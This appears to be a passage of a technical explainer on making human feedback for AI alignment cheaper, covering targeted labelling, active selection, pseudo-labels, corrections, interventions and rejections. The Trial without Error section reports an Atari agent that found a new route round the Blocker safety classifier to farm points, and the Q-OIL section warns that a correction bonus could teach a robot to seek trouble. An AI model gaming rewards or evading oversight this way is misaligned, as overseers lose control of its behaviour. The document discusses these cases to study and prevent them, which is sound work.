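Unlike the mixing that Banerjee and colleagues tried, correcting the loss requires pairs that both humans and the judge have labelled. Those pairs must resemble the ones that only the judge has labelled.

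The correction needs a new random sample of human labels as the policy's outputs change. At Lee and colleagues' price, each sample of 200 labels would cost about $134, though doctors' labels would cost more.

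## Choosing what people label and extending their labels

If a judge labels 75% of pairs correctly, three out of four human labels on randomly chosen pairs only confirm its verdicts. A developer needs random pairs to estimate an average, but choosing which pairs people see may be better for training. Choosing pairs differs from giving people a fixed share of the budget, which rarely helped in the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues.

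### Sending suspect pairs to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), look for the judge's probable mistakes and send those to people. GPT-4o first labels every pair. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, then calculates a reward gap for each pair:

gap = r(output the judge preferred) − r(the other output)

The gap is positive when the reward model ranks a pair the same way as the judge, and negative when it ranks the pair the opposite way. It can be negative even though the reward model was trained on the judge's labels, because the model learns patterns that hold across most pairs, and an isolated wrong label contradicts them.

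The developer sorts the pairs by gap and looks for the two places where the resulting curve bends sharply. Above the upper bend, the gaps are large and the judge's labels are mostly right. Below the lower bend, the labels are often wrong, so people label pairs from that region, except those with strongly negative gaps. For those pairs, the method assumes the judge was wrong and reverses the label.

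The next reward model trains on the human labels and on the pairs with large gaps. Each human label appears four times, so that the far more numerous model labels don't outweigh the human ones. In early rounds the developer also leaves out many pairs from the uncertain middle. The new reward model produces new gaps, and the cycle repeats.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues ran this cycle on a random quarter of each dataset. They measured preference accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model picks the right output. On Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the full dataset. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. The final reward model then labelled all the pairs.

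For the conversations, 6% is about 9,700 labels. At the RLAIF study's estimate of $0.67 per label, they would cost about $6,500, compared with $108,000 for the full dataset. All of these labels are for pairs in the chosen quarter, so people would label about 24% of that quarter.

The same number of human labels on random pairs raised accuracy by only about one point on conversations and two on summaries. Labelling a random 6% of pairs corrects only about 6% of the judge's mistakes. A test with GPT-4o mini as the judge showed that choosing the right pairs was not enough either.

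| Accuracy after five rounds | Conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition and no pairs left out | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

### Where the human labels came from

For these experiments, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues used existing labels from two public datasets instead of collecting new ones, and revealed each label when the method selected that example. Beforehand, they trained a reward model on the complete set of human labels, reversed the labels that didn't match its predictions, and treated the resulting labels as correct. This reversed 25% of the labels on conversations and 20% of those on summaries.

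The researchers did this because both datasets contain many annotation errors, which would otherwise get mixed up with the difficult pairs the method sends to people. But it makes the task easier in a way a real project could not copy, because the simulated annotator never contradicts the patterns a reward model can learn, whereas real annotators make more mistakes on difficult pairs. Preparing the labels also required the full human dataset that the method is meant to replace.

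It also changes what 89.6% means. If the test labels were altered at the same rate, a model that matched them perfectly would agree with the original annotators on only 75% of conversations. This probably explains why accuracy on summaries could reach 88%, even though the RLAIF study's reward model, trained on all the human labels, predicted only 79.3% of people's choices.

In support of the reversal, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues report that a policy trained on the altered conversation labels beat the starting model in 55.7% of comparisons, against 51.0% with the original labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, got the opposite result on the same collection of conversations. Reversing the labels with the smallest reward gaps lowered the trained policy's average score from 6.00 to 5.25, while removing suspect pairs instead raised it to 6.33.

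Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets and found that removing pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. Many of the suspect pairs had a vague prompt or two bad answers, so neither order was worth learning, and others were already labelled correctly. The two studies may disagree about reversal because they used different models and evaluators. A developer using RLTHF could drop the pairs at the bottom of the ranking instead of reversing their labels.

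Policies trained on RLTHF's labels beat the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons on conversations and 62.3% on summaries, slightly more often than policies trained on the full set of altered human labels (55.7% and 60.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so it is still unknown whether people would notice the difference.

Developers have used newly collected labels in a similar mix. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the first human-labelled set brought almost no improvement, while adding pairs curated by people and then by an automatic process brought steady gains. These results support curation in general, but they aren't evidence for RLTHF's way of choosing pairs. At that team's pace,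 the 9,700 labels in the conversation experiment would take three to five weeks, plus time to retrain the reward model between rounds.

### Choosing the most informative comparison

RLTHF needs a judge's labels to find suspect pairs. Active selection can start without any, because it chooses the comparison whose answer should reveal most about what people want. The usual measure is expected information gain:

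gain = H(average chance of an answer) − average of H(chance of that answer under each hypothesis)

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain.

Suppose the hospital thinks its doctors are equally likely to care most about brevity or about completeness. It could ask them about any of three pairs.

| Pair | Chance of choosing the first if doctors want brevity | Chance if they want completeness | Expected gain |
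|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary or complete summary | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Two nearly identical summaries | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Right diagnosis or wrong diagnosis | 95% | 95% | 0 |

For the first pair, the average chance is 50%, so the first term is 1. The second term is H(90%), or 0.47, so the difference is 0.53. If a doctor picks the short summary, the probability that doctors want brevity rises from 50% to 90%. Answers to the other two pairs would leave it at 50%.

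Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested a simpler rule in a simulation. They gave 100 items hidden values, simulated noisy comparisons between them, and measured how closely each method's estimates followed the hidden values. Their best method for small budgets, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds like a chess tournament. It favours pairs with a high p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that one item beats the other. This value is highest for an even match, at 0.25, and falls to 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance of winning.

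Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs scored with the Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. These savings may not carry over to language models, because a reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared. Here, 100 items make only 4,950 possible pairs, so 17,500 comparisons cover each pair more than three times on average. Swiss InfoGain also needs the answers from each round before it can choose the next pairs.

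The p(1 − p) rule also leaves out the second half of the information formula. In the hospital example, it gives the two nearly identical summaries the same maximum score as the useful pair, because it doesn't distinguish between a doctor having no preference and a developer not knowing the doctor's preference.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build this distinction into their model of how people answer. They represent outputs as points in space and a person's ideal output as another point. If D(a) and D(b) are the squared distances of outputs a and b from the ideal, then, with the sigmoid as the link,

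P(a preferred to b) = σ( (D(b) − D(a)) / (s · √(D(a)² + D(b)²)) )

The constant s sets how noisy the answers are. With s = 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Pair | D(a) | D(b) | Chance of choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 1 | 1.2 | 56% |
| Clearly different | 1 | 9 | 85% |
| Both far from the ideal | 100 | 108 | 53% |

People's answers are unreliable when two outputs are nearly identical, because the difference is small compared with the noise. Very different outputs can be just as hard to compare. If doctors want half a page, a one-line summary and a ten-page summary are both so far off that the choice between them reveals little. Nadagouda and colleagues assumed this pattern and did not measure it in people.

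Searching every possible pair for the most informative one takes a lot of computation, so the method calculates the ideal pair directly. The pair's midpoint is the current best guess at the person's ideal, and its two ends lie a moderate distance apart along the direction in which that guess is least certain. If a system can produce any output on request, as with the settings of a robot's controller, the person compares exactly this pair. Otherwise, the method finds a similar pair among the existing outputs. On Reddit summaries, it predicted one person's preferences about as well as the full search and chose its questions much faster, so it saved computation there but not human labels.

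The evidence for active selection is less encouraging when training a current language model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active with random selection at equal budgets while training policies with DPO on their own new outputs, and found random selection hard to beat. This is possibly because a strong policy's outputs are already varied and relevant, so a random pair is usually worth labeling.

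A developer can also choose the whole split of comparisons between human and model labellers. HyPER, a 2025 method that *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) summarises, predicts how good a reward model each split would produce, then picks the split with the best prediction. Its experiments did not include training a policy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* adds that the choice of comparisons affects how accurately the training data represents different groups of people.

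### Extending a few labels to the rest

Once people have labelled some pairs, a developer can train a model on those and have it label the rest, producing pseudo-labels. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used DPO to train a language model of 125 million parameters on human-labelled conversations. They then had it label the remaining conversations by choosing whichever answer had the higher β · log(π/π_ref), the reward implied by DPO. Finally, they trained larger models, of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on these pseudo-labels.

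The small model agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, but the policies trained on its labels scored as well as those trained on human labels, or better. Its mistakes were mostly on pairs where the two answers were similar in quality. A separate reward model scored the two answers 2.27 points apart on average where the small model agreed with people, and only 0.36 points apart where it didn't.

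Tao and Li also trained a policy using only the pairs on which the small model's labels contradicted people's. Its score still rose by 1.79 points, about two-thirds of the 2.61 points gained with all the pseudo-labels. Each policy had first learned to imitate the preferred answers, which probably helped whichever answer was labeled as better. If labels opposed to people's can produce most of the gain, the test is not very sensitive to label quality, which makes the equality less impressive. Reward models and GPT-4 scored the policies, and no people compared them.

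Pseudo-labels can also cover single answers that have never been part of a pair. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, use a small set of labelled pairs to find a reward threshold. Single answers above it count as good and those below it as bad. They choose the threshold δ that minimises

P(good) · P(reward below δ, if good) + P(bad) · P(reward above δ, if bad)

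Suppose good and bad answers are equally common, and their rewards follow bell curves with averages of 2 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is then 1, and about 16% of the pseudo-labels will be wrong. Training uses the threshold as the reward of an imaginary second answer, and answers labeled good should score above it and those labeled bad below it.

At the start, only the labelled pairs have any weight. Their weight then shrinks towards their share of the data, which is about 3% in the main experiment (611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single answers).

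With those 611 pairs, a version of Mistral 7B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.7%. The best competing method reached 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. But with Llama 3 8B and 611 pairs, the method only equalled its best competitor, at about 15%. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled, and a version of GPT-4 also judged the results. The experiment therefore tested how well the method learns from a few GPT-4 labels, and a few hundred human labels would probably be noisier.

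### Poor behaviour as free labels

Some data can be labelled without asking people. A robot that moves its joints at random will almost never walk, so its behaviour can be given a low reward without anyone watching it. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) recorded 50,000 random steps for each simulated task, gave every step the lowest possible reward, and trained the reward model on them before asking for any feedback.

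They also let the robot learn from the same data and try new behaviour before a teacher judged it. Otherwise, the teacher might first have judged flailing that the reward model already scored low. Leaving out either step gave worse results on one walking task.

Muslimani and Taylor tested their method by adding it to four existing algorithms on nine tasks, with a program as the teacher. The method significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made it significantly worse. They then ran a study with 16 people, who gave 40 or 48 preferences per training run on two simple balancing tasks. On each task, the method significantly improved either final performance or learning speed.

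Some random steps deserve more than the lowest reward, but giving it to all of them causes little error as long as the behaviour is poor. Labelling poor behaviour this way helps less with language models. A hospital could label scrambled or blank summaries as bad without human review, but its policy rarely writes them. The reward model would still need human labels to distinguish summaries with the right scan date from those with the wrong one.

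### Confident mistakes and random audits

All these ways of saving labels depend on a model's scores, which are least helpful when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the hospital's judge prefers the padded summary in 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, but the doctors would prefer the plain one in all 1,000. Because the judge is consistent, the reward model learns to reward padding and gives these pairs large positive gaps. RLTHF then treats them as reliable, so people never see them and the next reward model trains on them again.

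The threshold method can reinforce mistakes in the same way. It uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward, so training on an answer wrongly labelled good makes that answer more probable and raises its reward. Lee, Lim and colleagues try to limit this by relying on the labelled pairs early in training and re-estimating the threshold as the rewards change. This helps while the reward model is still unreliable, but it wouldn't expose a mistake that doesn't conflict with any of the labelled pairs.

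Before the human labelling starts, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have people check some confident labels, to catch a judge that has misunderstood the task. The check covers fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, at most about 160 in the conversation dataset. If 2% of the confident labels shared one mistake, people checking 160 would find about three examples, which would be hard to recognise as a pattern.

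Sending people more of the doubtful items helps only partly. In *ACT as Human* (2025), one model checked another's labels for mistakes so that people could correct them. When the human budget equalled the number of mistakes, models trained on the corrected data still fell short on all six datasets because the checking model had missed some errors. Adding a 10% buffer to the budget nearly closed the gap on four datasets and narrowed it on the other two. But the extra labels go to the next most doubtful items, so mistakes that the checking model confidently rates as correct are among the last that people review.

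A random audit also checks some of the confident labels. Suppose the hospital can collect 1,000 labels and has 8,000 pairs it considers reliable. The doctors could label 800 suspect pairs and a random sample of 200 reliable ones. If they reverse 10 of the 200, the error rate is probably between 2% and 9%, or roughly 200 to 700 wrong labels among the 8,000. If they reverse none, the rate is probably below 1.5%.

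Correcting ten labels barely improves the training data. But if someone reads the ten pairs and finds that most involve padding, the hospital can send the doctors other pairs in which the padded summary won, or rewrite the judge's instructions. The audit also gives every pair a known chance of getting a human label, which keeps statistical corrections possible.

Reviewers who can see the model's label may approve it without looking closely. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes planting deliberately wrong AI labels among the real ones to test whether reviewers catch them. The hospital could also hide the judge's verdict during the audit.

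A small audit will still miss rare mistakes. If one reliable-looking label in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 200 will contain no errors about 82% of the time. The audit will also miss mistakes that the reviewers and the judge both make. *JABER* (2026) addresses this problem by choosing which check to run next on an existing label. A second doctor who also skims past scan intervals would approve the same wrong date, so for at least part of the audit, reviewers should compare the summary with the original report line by line.

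## Learning from corrections and interventions

A reviewer who checks a summary line by line against the original hospital report usually learns what the summary should have said. If the reviewer records only that the summary is wrong, the developer doesn't get that information. A preference label with two possible values carries at most one bit. If the reviewer can instead change any one of 20 words to any of 1,000 others, there are 20,000 possible corrections, so the chosen correction carries up to about 14 bits.

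Training can still waste most of the information in a correction. Metz and colleagues compared simulated corrections with five other kinds of feedback on ten control tasks. They trained the reward model on corrections with the same loss as for ordinary comparisons. Expert policies supplied the corrections, and the researchers kept only those that raised the true score. Even so, corrections had no general advantage. Feedback that rated particular kinds of situation usually worked best.

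### A slightly better answer is enough

People rarely correct an output into the best possible version. A busy doctor may delete two lines of padding but not add a missing fact. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) showed that a system can learn from such partial improvements. In each round of coactive learning, the system shows an output y for an input x, and the person returns a somewhat better output ȳ instead of a score.

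The method assumes that an output's value to the person is a weighted sum of its features, w*·φ(x, y). Here φ lists the features and w* holds the person's weights, which the system doesn't know. The system keeps its own estimate w and shows the output with the highest w·φ(x, y). After each correction, it moves the estimate by the difference in features:

w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

Suppose a discharge summary has two features, the number of key facts and the number of lines. The doctor weights them 3 and −1, but the system currently weights them 1 and 1, so it wrongly favours long summaries.

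| Summary | Key facts | Lines | Value to the doctor | System's score before | System's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Padded | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | −3 |
| Trimmed | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | −1 |
| Complete | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The system shows the padded summary, and the doctor deletes two lines, which gives the trimmed one. The features differ by (0, −2), so the system's weights become (1, −1). The complete summary, which the doctor never had to write, now scores highest and is also the best one for the doctor.

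The correction raised the value from 3 to 5 when the best summary was worth 8, so it gained 40% of the possible improvement. Shivaswamy and Joachims call this fraction α. If a correction gains less than α, the shortfall is its slack, ξ. Their theorem limits the average regret, which is the average gap in value between the best output and the one shown. After T rounds, it is at most

(average ξ) / α + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

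where R is the greatest length a feature vector can have.

The proof compares the growth of w's length with the growth of w·w*. The system always shows the output it scores highest, so no correction scores higher under its current weights. The squared length of w therefore grows by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds w is at most 2R√T long. Each correction also raises w·w* by exactly the value the person gained. Since w·w* can't exceed the product of the two lengths, the total gain from all T corrections is at most 2R√T‖w*‖, and the average gain must shrink towards zero. Without slack, each gain is at least a fraction α of the remaining gap, so the average gap shrinks too.

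Halving the second term takes four times as many corrections. Weak corrections may raise regret by less than the formula predicts. In a simulation with web-search data, regret at α = 0.1 was much less than ten times the regret at α = 1, because many corrections gave more than the minimum improvement. The slack term doesn't shrink with time, and with noisy feedback regret levelled off above zero.

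Some corrections need no extra work from people. Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students searching with Google, and moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the ranking. The new order was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, judged by five assessors' relevance rankings.

The guarantee assumes that the system and the person use the same features. If the hospital's system has no feature for scan intervals, changing "six months" to "three months" produces a difference of zero, and the system learns nothing. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) tries to remove this limitation.

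### Pushing a robot's arm

A person next to a robot can correct it by pushing it. Many controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) treats the push as evidence of what the person wants. The method spreads the push smoothly along the planned path to estimate the path the person intended. It then shifts the weights in the robot's objective by the difference in features between the two paths, multiplied by a learning rate, and replans the rest of the movement.

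This is nearly the coactive update, though Bajcsy and colleagues derived it by assuming that people push in roughly the best way for their goal while trying to save effort. Ten participants corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. When the arm learned from their pushes with this update, they pushed for less time and with less force than when it returned to its old path, and its movements came closer to the intended ones. They rated the learning arm's understanding of the task at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the other arm, but didn't find the learning arm more predictable.

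The researchers had told the robot which two features mattered in each task. With more features, a push is ambiguous. Lowering a cup may also bring it closer to the laptop, and the update would change both weights even if the person cared only about height.

### What a takeover implies

A safety driver who grabs the wheel gives two kinds of feedback: a rejection of what the car was just doing, and a correction in the driving that follows. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) also uses the time before the takeover, when the driver did not intervene. The method trains a function Q(s, a) that assigns a cost to taking action a in situation s, with a threshold B between acceptable and unacceptable costs.

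| Part of the drive | What the method infers | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Driver leaves the car alone | The action was good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| Just before the takeover | The action or situation was bad | Q(s, a) > B |
| Driver steers | The driver's action beats any other action a′ | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) |

In a ten-second drive that ends in a takeover, a developer might count the first eight seconds as good enough and the last two as bad. Training penalises each broken constraint by the size of the violation. In tests on real and simulated driving, the method used about one minute of expert control to learn to avoid collisions.

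Leaving the car alone means that its behaviour was acceptable, but only if the driver was watching and would have stepped in as soon as it wasn't. Even then, the driver might have done something different.

Real people often wait before intervening. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The robot's individual actions were about equally good whether or not people intervened, but people tended to take over after the robot had stalled or lost ground for a while. Blaming only the last action before a takeover may therefore single out the wrong one, and people may have let some earlier actions pass out of patience.

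The corrections were also worse than the actions of a well-trained policy, and often followed a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore give the robot a bonus for trying what people did, without requiring it to copy them. A bonus for corrected steps could teach the robot to get into trouble so that people correct it. To prevent this, they estimate future rewards with a second function that ignores the bonus. The bonus fades without a schedule, since the robot needs fewer corrections as it improves. On real robots, success rates were 10 to 50% higher than with competing methods, and people had to intervene less.

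### Trial without Error

All these methods require a person to keep watching. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a program could learn what a person would reject well enough for the person to stop watching. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

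For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action. Each time, the game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block. They set its threshold low enough to catch nearly every catastrophe, which also caused some false alarms. The Blocker then replaced the person and supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

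| Game | Without oversight | With the person, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | More than 10,000 catastrophes | 0 |
| Space Invaders | More than 10,000 catastrophes | 0 |
| Road Runner | More than 10,000 (0.005 deaths per frame) | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed badly. A player who dies at the right moment can repeat part of the first level, which earned the agent more points than playing the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing similar. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, the retrained Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

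The Blocker also has to keep running. Agents that received large penalties but no blocking never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause seems to have been forgetting. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 games while it kept learning, and far fewer once the researchers switched learning off.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

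time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, catastrophes occurred only about once every 100,000 observations. Starting with such an agent would have raised the time to about 110 days. Training the supervisor therefore takes longer when the agent is safer. A single late action was enough to prevent any of the catastrophes, so the person needed no skill at the game.

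### Automating the correction too

The Blocker replaced human rejections, while a simpler procedure supplied the safe actions. In a related scheme from *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), a policy trained on human demonstrations takes over when a classifier detects an unsafe state.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates much more of the supervision. It trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A scheduler repeatedly chooses between the policy in training, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a task-specific program with steps such as opening the gripper and moving to an object. The scheduler learns from the results which of the three to use, and receives a small penalty for choosing help. It must sometimes let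 the policy work unaided, because otherwise the help could hide how much the policy has improved.

People controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% for a method that relied on a human operator, and the average success rate was higher (89.7% versus 83.7%). Human effort fell because programs made most of the corrections. People and programs together still intervened in 56% of steps.

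Someone had to prepare those programs. Lin and colleagues removed parts of the system on two tasks. Success fell to zero without the task-specific program, and to about 50% without the steering towards a demonstration. A comparison with an older automatic method shows why the program mattered. In one attempt to move a ring, the gripper closed on nothing. The older method steered the arm back to the demonstrated path and moved the empty gripper to the target, correcting the arm's position but not the missed grasp. The new method reopened the gripper and tried the grasp again.

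### Written feedback for language models

A doctor can correct a summary by writing a one-line comment and letting the model rewrite it. For summary B of the pneumonia case, the comment "check the date of the repeat scan" may be enough if the model can reread the report. The developer gives the model the report, its summary and the comment, and asks for a revision.

The developer can then train the model to write the revised summary from the report alone. Bai and colleagues used their rewritten answers this way, although a model wrote those critiques. Alternatively, the developer can treat the revision as preferred to the original and train with DPO. A language model's log-probability for a summary is a sum over its tokens, and the terms before the first change are the same in both versions, so they cancel in the DPO loss. Training then concentrates on "three" versus "six" and the text that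 follows.

Either way, somebody should check the revision. The model may ignore the comment, or fix the date and drop the size of the nodule.

### Weak critics and strong learners

A written comment may be useful even if its author couldn't have done the task. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a small model criticise a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. A 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised a 14-billion-parameter one on difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) and on following instructions (IFEval), and a 1.7-billion-parameter model criticised an 8-billion-parameter one on 60 competition maths problems (AIME).

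With one attempt per question, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on science, from 61.6% to 72.1% on instructions and from 71.7% to 75.0% on maths, a gain of only two problems. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was right.

| Critique | Science | Instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| A new one for each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% | 90.0% |
| One random critique, reused | 87.4% | 88.5% | not tested |
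| One misleading critique, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% | not tested |

For the last row, the researchers looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and reused it for all 16 answers to that question. On science questions, this removed the whole benefit of critiques. The harm was clearer with four attempts, where accuracy was 68.2% with the misleading critique and 74.8% without any critique.

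Scores on instructions rose ten points even when the critiques were misleading. This suggests that most of the improvement came from a second try rather than from the critique. Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique, which would have settled the point. The strong model also writes twice as many answers when it revises. Eight revised attempts still beat 16 unrevised ones on science (86.4% to 83.8%) and instructions (88.1% to 77.8%), but not on maths (85.0% to 86.7%).

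Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to do without the critic, a method they call on-policy critique distillation. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises them, and the strong model revises. A critique stays in the training data only if the revised answer is correct and the critique meets a rubric for relevance and usefulness. The strong model then reads its original answer twice, once with the critique f and once without it. Training minimises the sum over tokens of

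KL( π(next token | question, answer so far) ‖ π(next token | question, f, answer so far) )

Suppose that just before the scan date, the model gives "three" a probability of 20% without the critique and 80% with it. Training moves the 20% towards 80%, so the model learns to act as if it had received the critique. The model then writes new answers for the weak model to critique, which keeps the feedback on-policy.

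Average accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there until training ended. The science result is less convincing because average accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. A developer would need more labelled questions to know when to stop training.

### Is critiquing easier than judging or solving?

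Jin and colleagues argue that a weak model can criticise an answer more easily than it can solve the task or judge the result. A judge has to commit to a verdict, but a critic can point to a missing condition without knowing the answer, or suggest checking a date without knowing whether it is wrong.

The stronger model solved two more of the 60 problems when it had the maths critic's critiques, even though the critic solved only 40% of the problems itself in one attempt. This suggests that a weaker critic can help a stronger model, but a gain that small could easily be chance.

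The experiments didn't include a comparison with judging, which would require the same weak model to label pairs of answers and a second copy of the strong model to be trained on those labels. The method also relies on a filter, not the weak critic, to judge the revised answers. The filter checks them against known answers, which would be missing if nobody could judge the task. A developer who has known answers could train on them directly with a verifier. Without them, someone still has to decide whether a revision is better than the original, and the strong model may follow a bad comment.

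### When synthetic corrections can replace human ones

Synthetic corrections work best when a test independent of the corrector can show whether they helped, such as checking whether a robot inserted the plug or whether a maths answer matches the known one. A learner that also receives the test result as a reward can abandon corrections that don't work, while one that only imitates corrections can't. The corrections must also cover the failures that actually happen, so Lin and colleagues wrote a program that could recover from an empty grasp. They also kept a person ready to take over for safety, mostly early in training, because a test at the end of an attempt can't prevent damage during it.

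Discharge summaries have no such test. Suppose a summary correctly says the repeat scan is due in three months, and a model changes this to six months because that interval is common for smaller nodules. The new summary reads just as well, so a doctor who doesn't open the report will probably approve it. Training on this correction teaches the policy to write a specific, dangerous date, whereas wrongly rejecting the original would only have made a good summary less likely. With DPO, all of the training signal falls on that date and the text after it.

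Coactive learning can be used to estimate roughly how such errors add up. In the earlier example, suppose that in one round out of ten the corrector removes a key fact from the padded summary instead of two lines. The summary's value falls by 3 when it should have risen by 2, so the slack is 5. If the other nine rounds have no slack, the average is 0.5. With α = 0.4, the first term of the regret limit is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, and it stays there however many corrections follow.

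## When rejections alone are enough

Rejections are easier to give than corrections and do less harm when they are wrong, but they never identify a good output.

Suppose a doctor rejects 500 summaries. That feedback fits both the rule that only those 500 are unacceptable and the rule that every possible summary is unacceptable. Further rejections can disprove the first rule but never the second, and a policy that followed the second could not produce any summary.

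### Learning from one kind of example

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold analysed the reverse case, in which a learner sees only good examples. The learner receives valid sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if it makes a finite number of wrong guesses and then keeps to the right one.

Gold proved that no learner shown only valid sentences can always succeed if the possible languages include every finite language and at least one infinite one. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that if the learner guesses too large a language, every later sentence will fit the guess, so nothing will reveal the error. Examples labelled valid or invalid remove this problem. The learner can guess the infinite language until a sentence in it is labelled invalid, then treat the language as finite.

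Gold's result also applies to rejections if the "language" is the set of unacceptable outputs. If that set could be any finite list or all outputs, no learner can always identify it from rejections alone, even after eventually seeing every unacceptable output. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for detecting a model's false statements. Detection is as hard as Gold's problem when the detector learns only from correct statements, but it is always possible when the detector learns from both correct and false statements, labelled as such.

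In these theorems, a policy has to work out the exact boundary of what is acceptable, but a hospital only needs it to write acceptable summaries. For this easier task, though, rejections are less useful than acceptances, because a policy can repeat a summary of a report once it has seen that summary accepted, and it can't do this if it has seen only rejected ones.

Something other than the feedback must therefore supply the missing information. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) discusses a similar argument that if nobody tells children which sentences are ungrammatical, some other mechanism must stop them from learning too permissive a grammar. A learner that receives only rejections needs something to stop it from becoming too strict. A short list of options is enough if one of them is known to be right. For example, when a robot has four possible moves, three rejections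 identify the fourth as correct. Language models have far too many possible outputs for this, but they have a reference policy, which already produces some outputs much more often than others.

### Removing what people reject

In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) learn from rejections alone by using a reference policy and assuming that any output people wouldn't reject is acceptable. Their target policy is the reference policy with the rejected outputs removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to one.

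For a given report, let R(y) be the chance that a person rejects summary y, and let Z be the share of the reference policy's summaries that people reject. The target is

q(y) = π_ref(y) · (1 − R(y)) / (1 − Z)

To match this target, training maximises the average of log π(y) over summaries drawn from q. A developer with accepted summaries could use them as the draws from q. A developer with only rejections can expand the term 1 − R(y), which turns the average into

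[ (average of log π over the reference policy's summaries) − Z · (average of log π over the rejected ones) ] / (1 − Z)

Multiplying everything by (1 − Z)/Z doesn't change which policy is best, and it leaves the rejected summaries with a weight of 1. The average over the reference policy's summaries equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. The training objective to maximise is therefore

−(average of log π over rejected summaries) − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), with β = 1/Z

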